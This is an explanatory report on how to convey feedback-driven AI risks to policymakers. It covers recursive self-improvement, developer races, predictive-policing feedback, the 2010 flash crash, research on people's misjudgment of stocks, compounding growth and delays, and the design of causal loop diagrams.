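# Explaining feedback-driven AI risks to policymakers and the public

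## Feedback loops, delays and emergent behaviour in AI risk

Feedback-driven AI risks come from loops of cause and effect involving artificial intelligence (AI). For example, an AI system may help engineers build its successor, which may then help them build the next one even faster. Two companies may each release products early because the other does. A forecasting program may influence the data it uses for its next forecast. In such cases, harm can build up even if no component breaks and nobody intends it.

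Explaining feedback-driven AI risks to policymakers and the public means showing how a system changes over time, which many people find hard to picture. Researchers, officials and teachers do this with diagrams, graphs, written scenarios, role-play exercises and interactive models. Audiences may understand the system better, worry about it more or feel readier to act, and one of these effects can occur without the others. All these methods rely on a small vocabulary from system dynamics, the study of how quantities accumulate and influence one another.

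### The basic vocabulary

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. The water in a bath is a stock, and the flows are through the tap and the plughole. The level keeps rising as long as more water comes in than goes out, even while someone is turning the tap down.

In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction. Interest on a savings account raises the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. In a balancing loop, a change triggers a response that counteracts it. When a room cools, the thermostat switches the heating on, then switches it off once the room is warm again.

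Delay is the time between a cause and its effect, or between a problem and the response to it. Someone in a cold shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and is scalded a few seconds later. The bather was correcting an error, as a thermostat does, but overshot because the hot water took time to come through the pipe.

Emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole system that no single part intends or shows alone. For example, when one driver on a crowded motorway brakes lightly, each driver behind brakes a little harder, and a jam forms without an accident. The jam can travel backwards along the road while every driver in it is trying to go forwards.

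### Loop gain and the cost of delay

How much a reinforcing loop matters depends on its gain, which is the further change that one unit of change produces after one trip round the loop. Suppose that every improvement to a research tool makes possible a further improvement a fraction *f* as large. The first push then leads to a total of

1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1/(1 − *f*).

With *f* = 0.5, the additions are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the first push, and the total is 2 times that push. With *f* = 0.9, the total is 10 times the first push. At *f* = 1, every trip around the loop adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each addition is larger than the last until something the sum leaves out, such as money, electricity or ideas, runs short and the gain falls.

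Small errors in *f* matter far more when it is near 1. Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20. Two experts who nearly agree about the gain can therefore predict very different outcomes. The formula also leaves out time. At *f* = 0.9, ten trips round the loop bring the total only to about 6.9, and whether each trip takes a week or a year matters greatly to a government.

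A rule that fits a fast-growing quantity when drafting begins may fit badly when it takes effect. A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*D* in *T* months. If a legislature takes 18 months to make a law, something that doubles every 4 months grows about 23-fold in that time, and something that doubles every 7 months grows about 6-fold. Halving the delay to 9 months would cut the 23-fold growth to less than 5-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months. It also cites estimates of progress in algorithms. The highest, tenfold a year, implies a doubling in under 4 months, but others are much lower.

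### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving their successors. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the main stock is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls. The flow into this stock is new algorithmic improvements. Better algorithms yield more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements.

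Each arrow in that circle has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Multiplying the elasticities along the arrows gives the strength of the loop. If 1% better algorithms made AI models 2% more capable, and 1% more capable AI models sped up discovery by 0.3%, the loop would have a strength of 0.6. The model then adds to this the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which may be weak because the easy ideas are found first. If the sum exceeds 1, progress accelerates even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. If the sum is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate, and if it is below 1, the rate declines.

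This threshold is easy to confuse with *f* = 1 in the earlier formula, and an explainer should distinguish them. The formula shows whether the effects of a single push add up to a finite total. In the growth model, researchers work continuously, so the stock grows on both sides of the threshold, but the growth rate falls on one side and rises on the other.

There is fairly good evidence that better algorithms lead to more capable models. The reverse link is loosely supported too, since engineers at AI companies report that the models make them more productive. But nobody has a good measurement of how much research effort an extra unit of capability adds, and whether the loop sustains its own acceleration depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that it would if each added point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model performance, raised research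 productivity by 15%. They put the recent figure at about 9%, based on a company survey that they think overstates the benefit. They expect the figure to be rising.

It is conjecture that the loop will cross the threshold and stay above it. Research may run short of computing power for experiments, or AI may speed up only part of the work. For example, if two training processes use equal amounts of computing power, and AI improves one until it needs almost none but leaves the other unchanged, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and its early months could look just like lasting acceleration to people living through them.

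### Competition between developers and states

A developer that fears losing customers to a rival may release a system sooner and test it less. The rival sees the release and shortens its own schedule. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) describes a wider feedback loop between companies and governments, in which commercial pressure speeds up deployment, governments that see AI as a national security issue provide public funding, and that funding intensifies commercial competition.

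Several of the individual moves are documented. Kilian points to American measures to keep advanced chips out of the Chinese market, which created a black market and, on Kilian's account, sped up China's development of its own chip production. Whether one move caused another is harder to establish. China might have built chip plants anyway, and a company that releases a product early may be responding more to its investors than to its competitors. The link that matters most for safety is the one from rivalry to weaker testing. Kilian writes that competition "can" lead developers to hurry and "potentially" to cut corners, and argues for this plausible mechanism but does not measure it.

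An account of the race should also include the forces that slow it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If building data centres provokes opposition that limits further building, that is a balancing loop, and a diagram that leaves it out will exaggerate the danger.

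### Predictive policing

Predictive policing means forecasting where crime will occur in order to decide where to send patrols. It is a good teaching case because a reader can work through the loop with pencil and paper. In a simplified example, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but police records show 60 offences in North and 40 in South, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in North. The police send out 100 patrols each round, every patrol finds one offence wherever it goes, and only these finds enter the records.

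If the police divide patrols in proportion to the records, 60 patrols go to North and find 60 offences, and 40 go to South and find 40. The totals become 120 and 80, still a 60/40 split, so the new data seem to confirm the forecast. Each extra percentage point in North's share of the records adds exactly one point to its share of new records, so the original error neither grows nor shrinks. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more records, all the new records come from North, although South's residents suffer as much crime as before. Once the program drops the old records, as PredPol, the best-known commercial program, does, only records from North remain.

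Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process mathematically and proposed a correction: the more often patrols visit a district, the more of their finds the program should discard. In the example it would throw out 60% of North's 60 new records and 40% of South's 40, which leaves 24 in each. Repeating the three procedures gives these totals:

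| Procedure | New records in round 1 (North/South) | Total after round 1 | Total after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to records | 60/40 | 120/80 (60% North) | 360/240 (60% North) |
| All patrols to the higher district | 100/0 | 160/40 (80% North) | 560/40 (93% North) |
| In proportion, with the correction | 24/24 | 84/64 (57% North) | about 183/163 (53% North) |

The steady 60/40 in the first row is an average across runs. Ensign and colleagues show that when chance decides where each patrol goes, the long-run split is random, with probabilities that depend only on the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, most runs end within about 5 percentage points of 60%. With 6 and 4, the typical spread is about 15 points, so a small initial record can lock in almost any split.

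Unequal crime rates strengthen the feedback loop. If patrols find an offence on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, even allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime eventually sends all of them to the 11% district, because its small advantage compounds with each round. In a simulation based on drug offences in Oakland, California, the area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model moved towards giving it all of them. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the effect because those records do not depend on where officers go, but it does not remove the effect in the model.

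*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays a journalist's comparison that helps explain why. PredPol borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Seismographs are everywhere and record earthquakes wherever they strike, but police on patrol record only the offences they see.

The evidence from real cities is less clear. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, where officers received patrol maps drawn up by an algorithm on some days and by a human analyst on others. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. The finding deserves weight as field evidence, but with some reservations.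 The program used crimes reported by the public, so the feedback loop was weak from the start. Because the two kinds of map alternated at random in the same divisions, a slow distortion of the records could have affected both. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several researchers behind the original study of the Los Angeles trials held a financial stake in PredPol.

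Evidence on the long-run effects of predictive policing comes mainly from simulations. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive*, modelled 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback both in predictive policing and in the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. The predictive method was fairer on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier work on Oakland would suggest. Researchers have observed that patrols follow forecasts and that officers record what they find, but how far the loop escalates in a given city, and which groups it disadvantages, is still inferred from models.

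### Interacting agents and the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. In a joint report that autumn, the two federal market regulators traced the fall to an interaction between automated trading programs. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The exchange's safety mechanism then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices began to rise.

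None of these programs contained an instruction to crash the market. The fall emerged from their interaction, much as the motorway jam emerges from ordinary braking, and the five-second halt worked by interrupting the loop. The trades are on record, but their relative importance is disputed, partly because American prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing large orders that day that he meant to cancel. The episode is only an analogy for present-day AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions with little supervision. The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, while agents that adapt to one another could calm a swing as well as enlarge it.

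### Why lists of hazards miss these risks

Official risk registers usually list each hazard separately, with a likelihood and a severity. Discussions of AI risk have tended to divide hazards into accidents, where a system fails, and misuse, where a person uses it to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that some dangers, such as AI's possible effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence, fit neither category, and proposed adding a structural perspective to these two.

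Kilian describes structural risks as dynamics that arise as advanced AI spreads through society, including incentives, imbalances of power and chains of events that act back on their own causes. Kilian sorts them into three categories by origin. In the first, a social condition comes first, as when competition leads a company to release an unsafe model. In the second, the technology comes first, as when a capable system makes it easier to design a weapon. The third is the harmful feedback loop, in which the interaction between the two is the main danger. Kilian concedes that this division is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and listing risks in separate rows has a related flaw. A race between developers raises the chance of an accident, puts stronger tools within reach of criminals and makes rival states more suspicious, all at once. Giving these three risks independent likelihoods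 would hide their common cause.

If nearly every AI risk has some structural cause, the label "structural risk" excludes very little. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on which Kilian builds, warns that a category of risks in which structure is "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Feedback loops are the more definite part of the idea, because a critic can ask what each causal link is and how strong it is.

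The policing example shows how a list can mislead. A register might list biased historical data, with a one-off correction of the records as the remedy. Officials would reset North and South to 50 each and close the item. But because the rule sends every patrol to the district with more records, the first chance difference between the two would bring back the 100/0 split.

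## Finding out what the audience misunderstands

Officials who reset the policing records and mark the issue as resolved may know all the facts and still wrongly predict how the system will behave. Psychologists and system dynamics researchers have studied several such errors. People misjudge how quantities accumulate and how fast compounding growth is. They also forget delayed effects that are already on their way, and look for a planner behind unplanned patterns.

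An explanation that corrects one error may not correct another, so it makes sense to find out which error an audience is making before choosing how to explain the risk. For example, a graph of exponential growth won't help a minister who understands doubling but thinks the world's stock of AI chips shrinks as soon as investment falls.

### Misjudging accumulation

Stock-flow failure is the error of inferring a stock's path from the shape of its flows. For example, someone sees the inflow falling and concludes that the stock is falling too, even though the inflow still exceeds the outflow.

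In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students at MIT a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water running in and out. They asked the students to sketch how the amount of water in the tub changed over time. Gonzalez and Dutt report in *Learning to Control a Dynamic Task* that only 36% got it right.

The students may have had trouble with the graphs, or not tried very hard. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, tested explanations like these with a different problem. A graph shows how many people enter and leave a department store each minute for 30 minutes. Two questions ask when the most people entered and when the most left, which requires only reading the graph. The other two ask when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were. The store is fullest at minute 13, where the two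 lines cross, because more people enter than leave before then and more leave than enter afterwards. It is emptiest at the end, because it loses twice as many people after minute 13 as it gained before.

Graduate students on an MIT course, most of them with technical degrees, studied a graph of people entering and leaving a store each minute. Of the 173 students, about 95% answered each graph-reading question correctly, but only 44% knew when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answer for when it was fullest, given by 29%, was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people expect a stock (the number of people in the store) to follow the same pattern as its flows (arrivals and departures).

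They then changed the task in various ways to see whether people would do better:

| Possible explanation | Change to the task | Correct on when the stock was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Too much data | 12 minutes of data instead of 30 | 52%, against 44% |
| Confusing graphs | The same numbers in a table or in sentences | 54% (table) and 47% (sentences), against 52% for a line graph |
| Unfamiliar setting | A bathtub, or the distance between two cars | 23% (bathtub) and 38% (cars), against 22% for the store |
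| Too little effort | Permission to leave early after answering everything correctly | 16%, against 19% |

Chance could account for all these differences. But the comparison of settings had only 13 to 18 people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The other comparisons were larger, and together they make it hard to blame the error on poor graph reading or laziness. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, came to a similar conclusion with 957 people online. About 98% of answers were correct when participants judged which of two areas between the lines was larger, but only 18% of participants could say when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. Those who were better at comparing areas did no better on these questions.

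People improved only slowly when told they were wrong. In their experiment on effort, Cronin and colleagues marked the wrong answers and let students try again. Of the 27 who had missed the question about when the store was fullest, four got it right on the second attempt. Nearly a fifth of the group did not solve it within the hour.

One of their exercises would make a quick screening test. Ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave. How many are inside after each of the first five minutes? The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, but nearly half of 37 undergraduates got it wrong, and most of those students wrote 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5. None of the students who failed this exercise could afterwards tell from a simple graph when a store was fullest, while about half of the others could.

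Other researchers attribute more of the errors to the form of the task. Fischer, Degen and Funke (2015) reported in *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning With Verbal Formats* that most people succeed when the problem is put in words. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Fischer and Gonzalez in which fewer people failed when the questions emphasised the overall trend rather than a single moment.

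These findings seem to conflict with the table above, where sentences helped no more than a graph. But the sentences that Cronin and colleagues used only listed 24 numbers, minute by minute, and readers still had to work out that they should compare arrivals with departures. "More people came in than went out until lunchtime, and then more went out than came in" makes that comparison for them. Many people may be able to use the principle once somebody points it out, but not think to look for it themselves. That can't be the full explanation, because the students who wrote 5 five times had been explicitly told to count the people in the store.

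The dispute matters less for an explainer than it might seem. Any graph of flows should have a written note beside it of when the inflow exceeds the outflow. It also helps to test people on the format they will see later, because an official who answers correctly from a sentence may still misread a newspaper chart of chip sales.

Rapid growth can hide the error. If the net inflow to a stock grows exponentially, the stock eventually does too, so someone who assumes that they always follow the same pattern will be right by accident. People may therefore describe the boom in AI computing correctly and go wrong only when it slows. Cronin and colleagues make a similar point about the climate. Greenhouse gas emissions were roughly double the rate at which natural processes removed the gases, so the amount in the atmosphere would keep rising even as emissions fell, until emissions matched the rate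 of removal. Most adults in earlier experiments expected the amount to follow emissions. A diagnostic question should therefore include a flow that falls.

Gonzalez and Dutt found some evidence that falling inflows are also harder to manage. Their participants tried to keep a simulated tank at 4 gallons for 100 rounds, adding or draining water to offset an inflow they didn't control. The level averaged 4.3 gallons when this inflow rose steadily and 5.9 when it fell steadily, although the total inflow was the same. But a falling inflow is heaviest at the start, when participants have had the least practice. In a second experiment, with curved inflows, the gap in the tank's level disappeared over the last 50 rounds, so practice seems to help, at least with this tank.

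### Underestimating compounding growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a compounding quantity grows. *Intuition and exponential growth* illustrates it with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each following square. The 64th square alone would need about 9 quintillion grains (a 9 followed by 18 zeros).

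Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave people the first few values of a growing series, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger when the series grew faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the estimates.

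Asking for a single estimate can hide the bias. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Overall, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, but a researcher who asked only about the second day would have concluded that people were overestimating the outbreak.

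Meikle and Bonner (2024), in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, applied this research to AI. They argue that people may fail to see where rapid growth leads, and may also reject the conclusion because they dislike it. The paper reports two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to a University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. Participants resisted unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle had earlier tested both ideas in six studies of online participants in the United States for a doctoral thesis, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018). The samples and results that follow come from the thesis.

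The clearest evidence that people underestimate compound growth comes from a study unrelated to AI. Meikle asked 455 people to estimate, without calculating, how much a $1 deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years. At 10% interest, 61% guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 100% interest, which doubles the deposit every year, 92% guessed too low for year 20. In that case the correct figure is about $1.05 million, and the typical answer was off by $1.03 million.

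Whether this error makes people underestimate AI is less certain. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would manage various tasks, including some that computers could already do. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although a program had done so earlier in 2017. The median for identifying types of cancer was 2030, although Meikle dates that achievement to 2016. But people can be unaware of recent advances without misjudging exponential growth. Meikle also compared the forecasts of another 388 people with those of surveyed AI experts and found that the public expected progress sooner, the opposite of what Meikle had predicted. Those asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs gave a median date of 2040, while the experts' median was 2045.

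To study the rejection of unwelcome conclusions, Meikle asked 802 people to compare the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees, and to choose a yearly rate of improvement for computers. They then saw what their answers implied for 50 years later and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. Agreement averaged 4.29 when the comparison was with humans and 4.54 with chimpanzees. Among people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. People were therefore slightly less willing to follow their own assumptions when the result threatened human superiority.

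In another study, 639 people rated how much they agreed with forecasts about technology in 2060. Some read that computers would be able to do most human tasks. Others read the same forecast with "thus creating mass unemployment" or a promise of more freedom added. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain forecasts, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. Part of that drop may be reasonable, because someone can believe that machines will be able to do most jobs but doubt that mass unemployment will follow, and participants had no way to say so.

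Meikle also expected people to have more trouble with fast growth when the outcome was unpleasant. In a study of 909 people, unpleasant outcomes reduced agreement, and so did the fastest growth rate compared with the slowest, but the two effects did not clearly reinforce each other. Meikle thought the sample might have been too small to detect this. An explainer should therefore check separately for trouble with fast growth and reluctance to accept an unpleasant outcome. Doubling times or logarithmic graphs may help people who can't do the arithmetic, but they don't give people who can do it any new reason to accept the answer.

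People who explain exponential growth also make mistakes with it. In the University of Kansas press release, Meikle asks whether the reader would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and says the penny would come to "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is 2⁶⁴ cents, or about 184 quadrillion dollars, which is a million times as much. Twenty doublings multiply a number by roughly a million, so the published figure is what the penny would be worth after about 44 doublings. The error may have got through because the penny is still the better choice. A reader who knows only that the answer should be surprisingly large can't tell that this one is far too small.

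An audience can also have good reasons to doubt that exponential growth will continue. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. METR has described the growth in AI capabilities since 2019 as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data instead and found that growth had already passed its steepest point. The paper offered this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rival forecast. Someone who expects AI progress to slow may be wrong, but that expectation is not exponential growth bias. A fair test would have one question about what will happen if time horizons keep doubling and another about whether they will.

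### Forgetting what is already on its way

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1989) used a board game about supplying beer to study how people handle delays. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. The beer takes several weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs money, and failing to supply one costs twice as much.

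Customers buy four cases of beer a week at first, then eight for the rest of the game. The retailer runs short and orders more. Nothing arrives for weeks, so the retailer orders still more, and the wholesaler does the same as those orders come in. By the time the factory reacts, its orders have grown far more than the customers' did. Then all the beer arrives, and the players stop ordering because they have too much. On average, teams' costs were about ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule.

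Sterman estimated the rule each player seemed to be following. Most responded to their current stock and largely ignored the supply line, the beer they had ordered but not yet received. On average, they gave it about a third of the weight they gave their stock. Only the retailer could see what customers were buying, which explains some of the confusion further up the chain, but all four players knew what they had ordered. Afterwards, many blamed customers for wild swings in demand. A briefer can look for the same habit by asking what caused a boom and bust, since people who overlook the delay will tend to blame somebody outside the system.

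AI policy also has supply lines. A government that needs people to test AI models may keep recruiting because the queue of untested models isn't shrinking, even though enough recruits are already in training. Similarly, when a company stops starting new training runs, those already under way may still produce releases for months, so it is a mistake to expect new models to stop appearing immediately.

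### Looking for someone in charge

When a drop of ink falls into a glass of water, each ink molecule moves at random, and some travel back towards the drop. The ink still spreads because more of its molecules start inside the drop than outside it, so more leave than return. Students often explain the spreading by saying that the ink is trying to reach the clear water.

Michelene Chi, a psychologist who studies how people learn science, has argued that such mistakes come from applying the wrong kind of explanation. Blood circulation can be explained as a sequence of steps with one leading part, the heart, which pumps blood along a route. Diffusion cannot be explained this way, because all the molecules move at once and none directs the others. In *Misconceived Causal Explanations for Emergent Processes* (2012), Chi, Roscoe and colleagues suggested that students lack a general idea of how a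 pattern can emerge without a controlling agent. When they taught students this idea directly, the students learned more about diffusion.

An audience thinking in the same way about the 2010 flash crash would ask who crashed the market. With AI, it might look for a reckless executive or a machine with a plan. This extrapolation from science lessons to politics has limits. Unlike molecules, companies make choices, and sometimes an executive really has made a reckless decision. An explainer who replaces every culprit with "the system" may leave people thinking that nobody could have acted differently.

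### Four questions for an AI audience

The following questions adapt these tasks to AI. People should answer them in writing, with reasons, before any discussion, so that the most confident person doesn't answer for everyone. Nobody has validated the questions on policymakers, so it's best to treat a wrong answer as a reason to ask more. A briefer can later ask the same questions with different numbers to see what people learned.

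> A country installs 100,000 AI chips in January, 90,000 in February, and 10,000 fewer each month after that. It retires 35,000 old chips every month. At the end of which month does it have the most chips in use?

The answer is July, when the country installs 40,000 chips and retires 35,000. In August it installs only 30,000, so the total starts to fall. An answer of January suggests the correlation heuristic, because installations peak then. People who choose October, the last month with any installations, have probably forgotten the retirements. People who say they need the starting number of chips are confusing the size of a stock with its direction. That number would change the total in every month but not which month is highest.

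> An AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour. If that length doubles every four months, how long will the tasks be after one year, two years and four years?

There are three doublings in a year, so the answers are 8 hours, 64 hours and 4,096 hours, the last of which is about two years of full-time work. Someone who answers 4, 7 and 13 hours is adding an hour every four months, which is the straight-line pattern from the coronavirus study. Someone who answers 6, 12 and 24 hours has counted the doublings correctly but multiplied their number by two instead of doubling that many times.

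A briefer should then ask whether the doubling will last four years, and why. "They'll run out of computing power for experiments" is a serious objection, and some experts share it. Someone who calculates 4,096 hours and says only that it can't happen may be rejecting an unwelcome result, but one answer isn't enough to tell. Meikle's evidence came from comparing groups. A briefer with a large audience could do the same by telling one half about a welcome consequence of a forecast and the other half about an unwelcome one, then asking both how likely the forecast is.

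> A safety agency needs 40 more people to test AI models. From January it recruits 10 at the start of each month, and they begin work after six months of training. When should it stop recruiting?

The agency should stop recruiting after the April intake, when 40 people are in training, even though none of them has started work. If it waits until 40 are at work, it will stop at the start of October, after recruiting 90. People who choose October are ignoring the supply line, as the beer-game players did. Some may say that the agency should recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. That is sensible, and it shows that they have counted the people in training.

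> Over a year, three competing AI companies each cut their safety testing from 12 weeks to 6. Investigators find no agreement between the companies, and the managers of all three say they would have preferred to keep the 12 weeks. How could this have happened?

A good answer describes the loop, in which each company shortened its tests to keep up with the others' releases, which gave the others a reason to shorten theirs again. Someone who insists on a secret deal or a ringleader may be looking for someone in control. A respondent who says the managers could be lying has made no error, provided they can see that the cuts could happen without a lie. Saying that nobody is to blame is a different mistake, since each company still chose to cut its tests. It helps to ask what would stop the cuts. People who have understood the loop tend to suggest something that changes the situation for all three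 companies at once, such as a minimum testing period, while people who have not may suggest replacing one company's chief executive.

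## Drawing the causes as diagrams and small models

A causal loop diagram can show with a few arrows how three companies each came to halve their safety testing, which would take a paragraph to describe. It joins variables with signed arrows to show which feedback loops reinforce a change and which balance it. A system dynamics model adds stocks, flows and equations, so that a computer can calculate how much each variable changes and when.

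### From a story to a diagram

The work starts with plain sentences, such as "When one company shortens its tests, it releases sooner, and its rival shortens its own tests to keep up." In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe skipping this step when they modelled a pause in AI development for the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme of volunteer research projects. They began directly in modelling software and built detailed parts that would not fit together. They made progress once they wrote "causal stories", short accounts of the loops they thought mattered. Half the team then looked for evidence for and against the stories while the other half drew them as maps.

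The next step is to name variables that can rise and fall, such as "weeks of safety testing" rather than "race to the bottom." Each arrow then gets a plus sign if the two variables move in the same direction, or a minus sign if they move in opposite directions, assuming nothing else changes.

> Company A's testing time → (+) Company B's testing time → (+) Company A's testing time

Both signs are plus even though both quantities are shrinking, because a plus doesn't mean growth or improvement. To classify a loop, count its minus signs. An even number, including zero, makes it reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing. Another part of the story works against the race:

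> Testing time → (−, delay) accidents → (+) public pressure → (+, delay) testing time

This loop has one minus, so it balances. Less testing eventually leads to demands for more. Modellers usually mark a delay with two short strokes across the arrow. Without these marks, a reader may think public pressure will stop the race before it does any harm.

The usual definition of the signs fails when an arrow runs from a flow to a stock. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) defines a plus as an increase causing an increase, or a decrease causing a decrease. But in the AI chip question, installations fell every month while the number in use kept rising until July. A safer reading of a plus is "more of this leaves more of that than there would otherwise have been". Where accumulation matters,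 a stock-and-flow diagram is clearer. It draws each stock as a box and each flow as a pipe with a valve, so the reader can see that a smaller inflow still adds to the stock.

The next step is to remove variables the diagram doesn't need. WillPetillo and colleagues kept a variable only if it helped complete a loop in one of their main stories, and each story had to be supported by research and concern rules that could limit AI capabilities. Known patterns can also help, such as "limits to growth", in which a reinforcing loop runs into a constraint. Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) apply this pattern to the rising expense, environmental damage and social harm of ever larger AI systems. The last step is to simulate the story, because a diagram can look convincing even if the system it describes would not behave as its author expects.

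### Whether readers understand the diagrams

Cascade Institute's *Causal Loop Diagrams Handbook Summary* (2024) says that the diagrams require no specialised knowledge but warns that they can be counter-intuitive. The experiments suggest that the warning deserves more attention than the claim about specialised knowledge.

The most relevant test involved 14 police and municipal professionals who already knew about youth crime. In *Do Causal Loop Diagrams Stimulate the Use of Information and Systems Thinking?*, Veldhuis, Smits-Clijsen and colleagues gave them a written analysis and a causal loop diagram of the problem, varying which came first. Participants thought aloud about why youth crime was rising and what an intervention would do. The researchers counted the variables participants mentioned and looked for signs of systems thinking, such as tracing a chain of causes back to its start.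 Participants who read the analysis first improved on both measures after seeing the diagram, but those who saw the diagram first did not improve significantly after reading the analysis.

The comparison between the diagram alone and the text alone was inconclusive. Veldhuis and colleagues also call the diagram "as effective" as the text, but 14 people are too few to show that two methods work equally well. Participants used little of the information in either form.

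Showing the text first also fits participants' comments in a crowdsourced study, *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (2020). They found unfamiliar kinds of graph hard to follow and used written summaries alongside them to work out what was causing what.

The size of a diagram matters as well. *Enhancing Economic Literacy through Causal Diagrams* (Pavlov, Smirnova and Smirnova, 2025) describes three exercises with a university economics class. In the first, 15 students in five teams answered three questions about national income, then answered them again using a diagram with 24 variables and 32 arrows. The teams' correct answers fell from 12 out of 15 to 10. A drop this small could easily be chance, but there was no sign of the improvement the researchers expected. Ten of the 15 students still said the diagram had helped them understand the subject. Asking an audience what a diagram shows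 is therefore a better test of understanding than asking whether it helped.

The students also tried to add the arrowheads and signs to a blank version of the diagram. They got 24% of the directions and 37% of the signs right, which is worse than guessing, so it's likely that many students left arrows unmarked. A later exercise used a single loop of spending and income, with eight variables and eight arrows, and supplied the relevant textbook passages. Students got 70% of the directions and 64% of the signs right. When they filled in the same diagram again after seeing the solution, they got 83% and 70%. The smaller diagram, the passages and the extra practice could each explain some of the gain. Even then, one student was unsure whether arrows "point to the thing they caused or are causing".

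A larger experiment suggests that a diagram can make people's choices worse. In *How causal information affects decisions*, 88.8% of participants chose correctly on a familiar topic with no added information, compared with 82.7% of those given a written account of the causes and 80.1% of those given a diagram. The difference between the text and the diagram could be due to chance, but the drop from no information to either one was too large to be explained by chance.

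Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, suspected that such diagrams contained more information than people needed to make a particular decision. In their first experiment, 263 Americans advised fictional people on managing their weight. Some saw a large diagram based on a British government map of obesity, whose full version has more than 100 variables. Others saw only the arrows relevant to each question, or no diagram. Over five experiments, the small diagrams led to the best decisions. Highlighting the relevant path in a large diagram also helped, while adding even a little unneeded information made decisions worse. People who chose the most complex information did worse, so showing officials the whole map may not help them, even if they ask for it.

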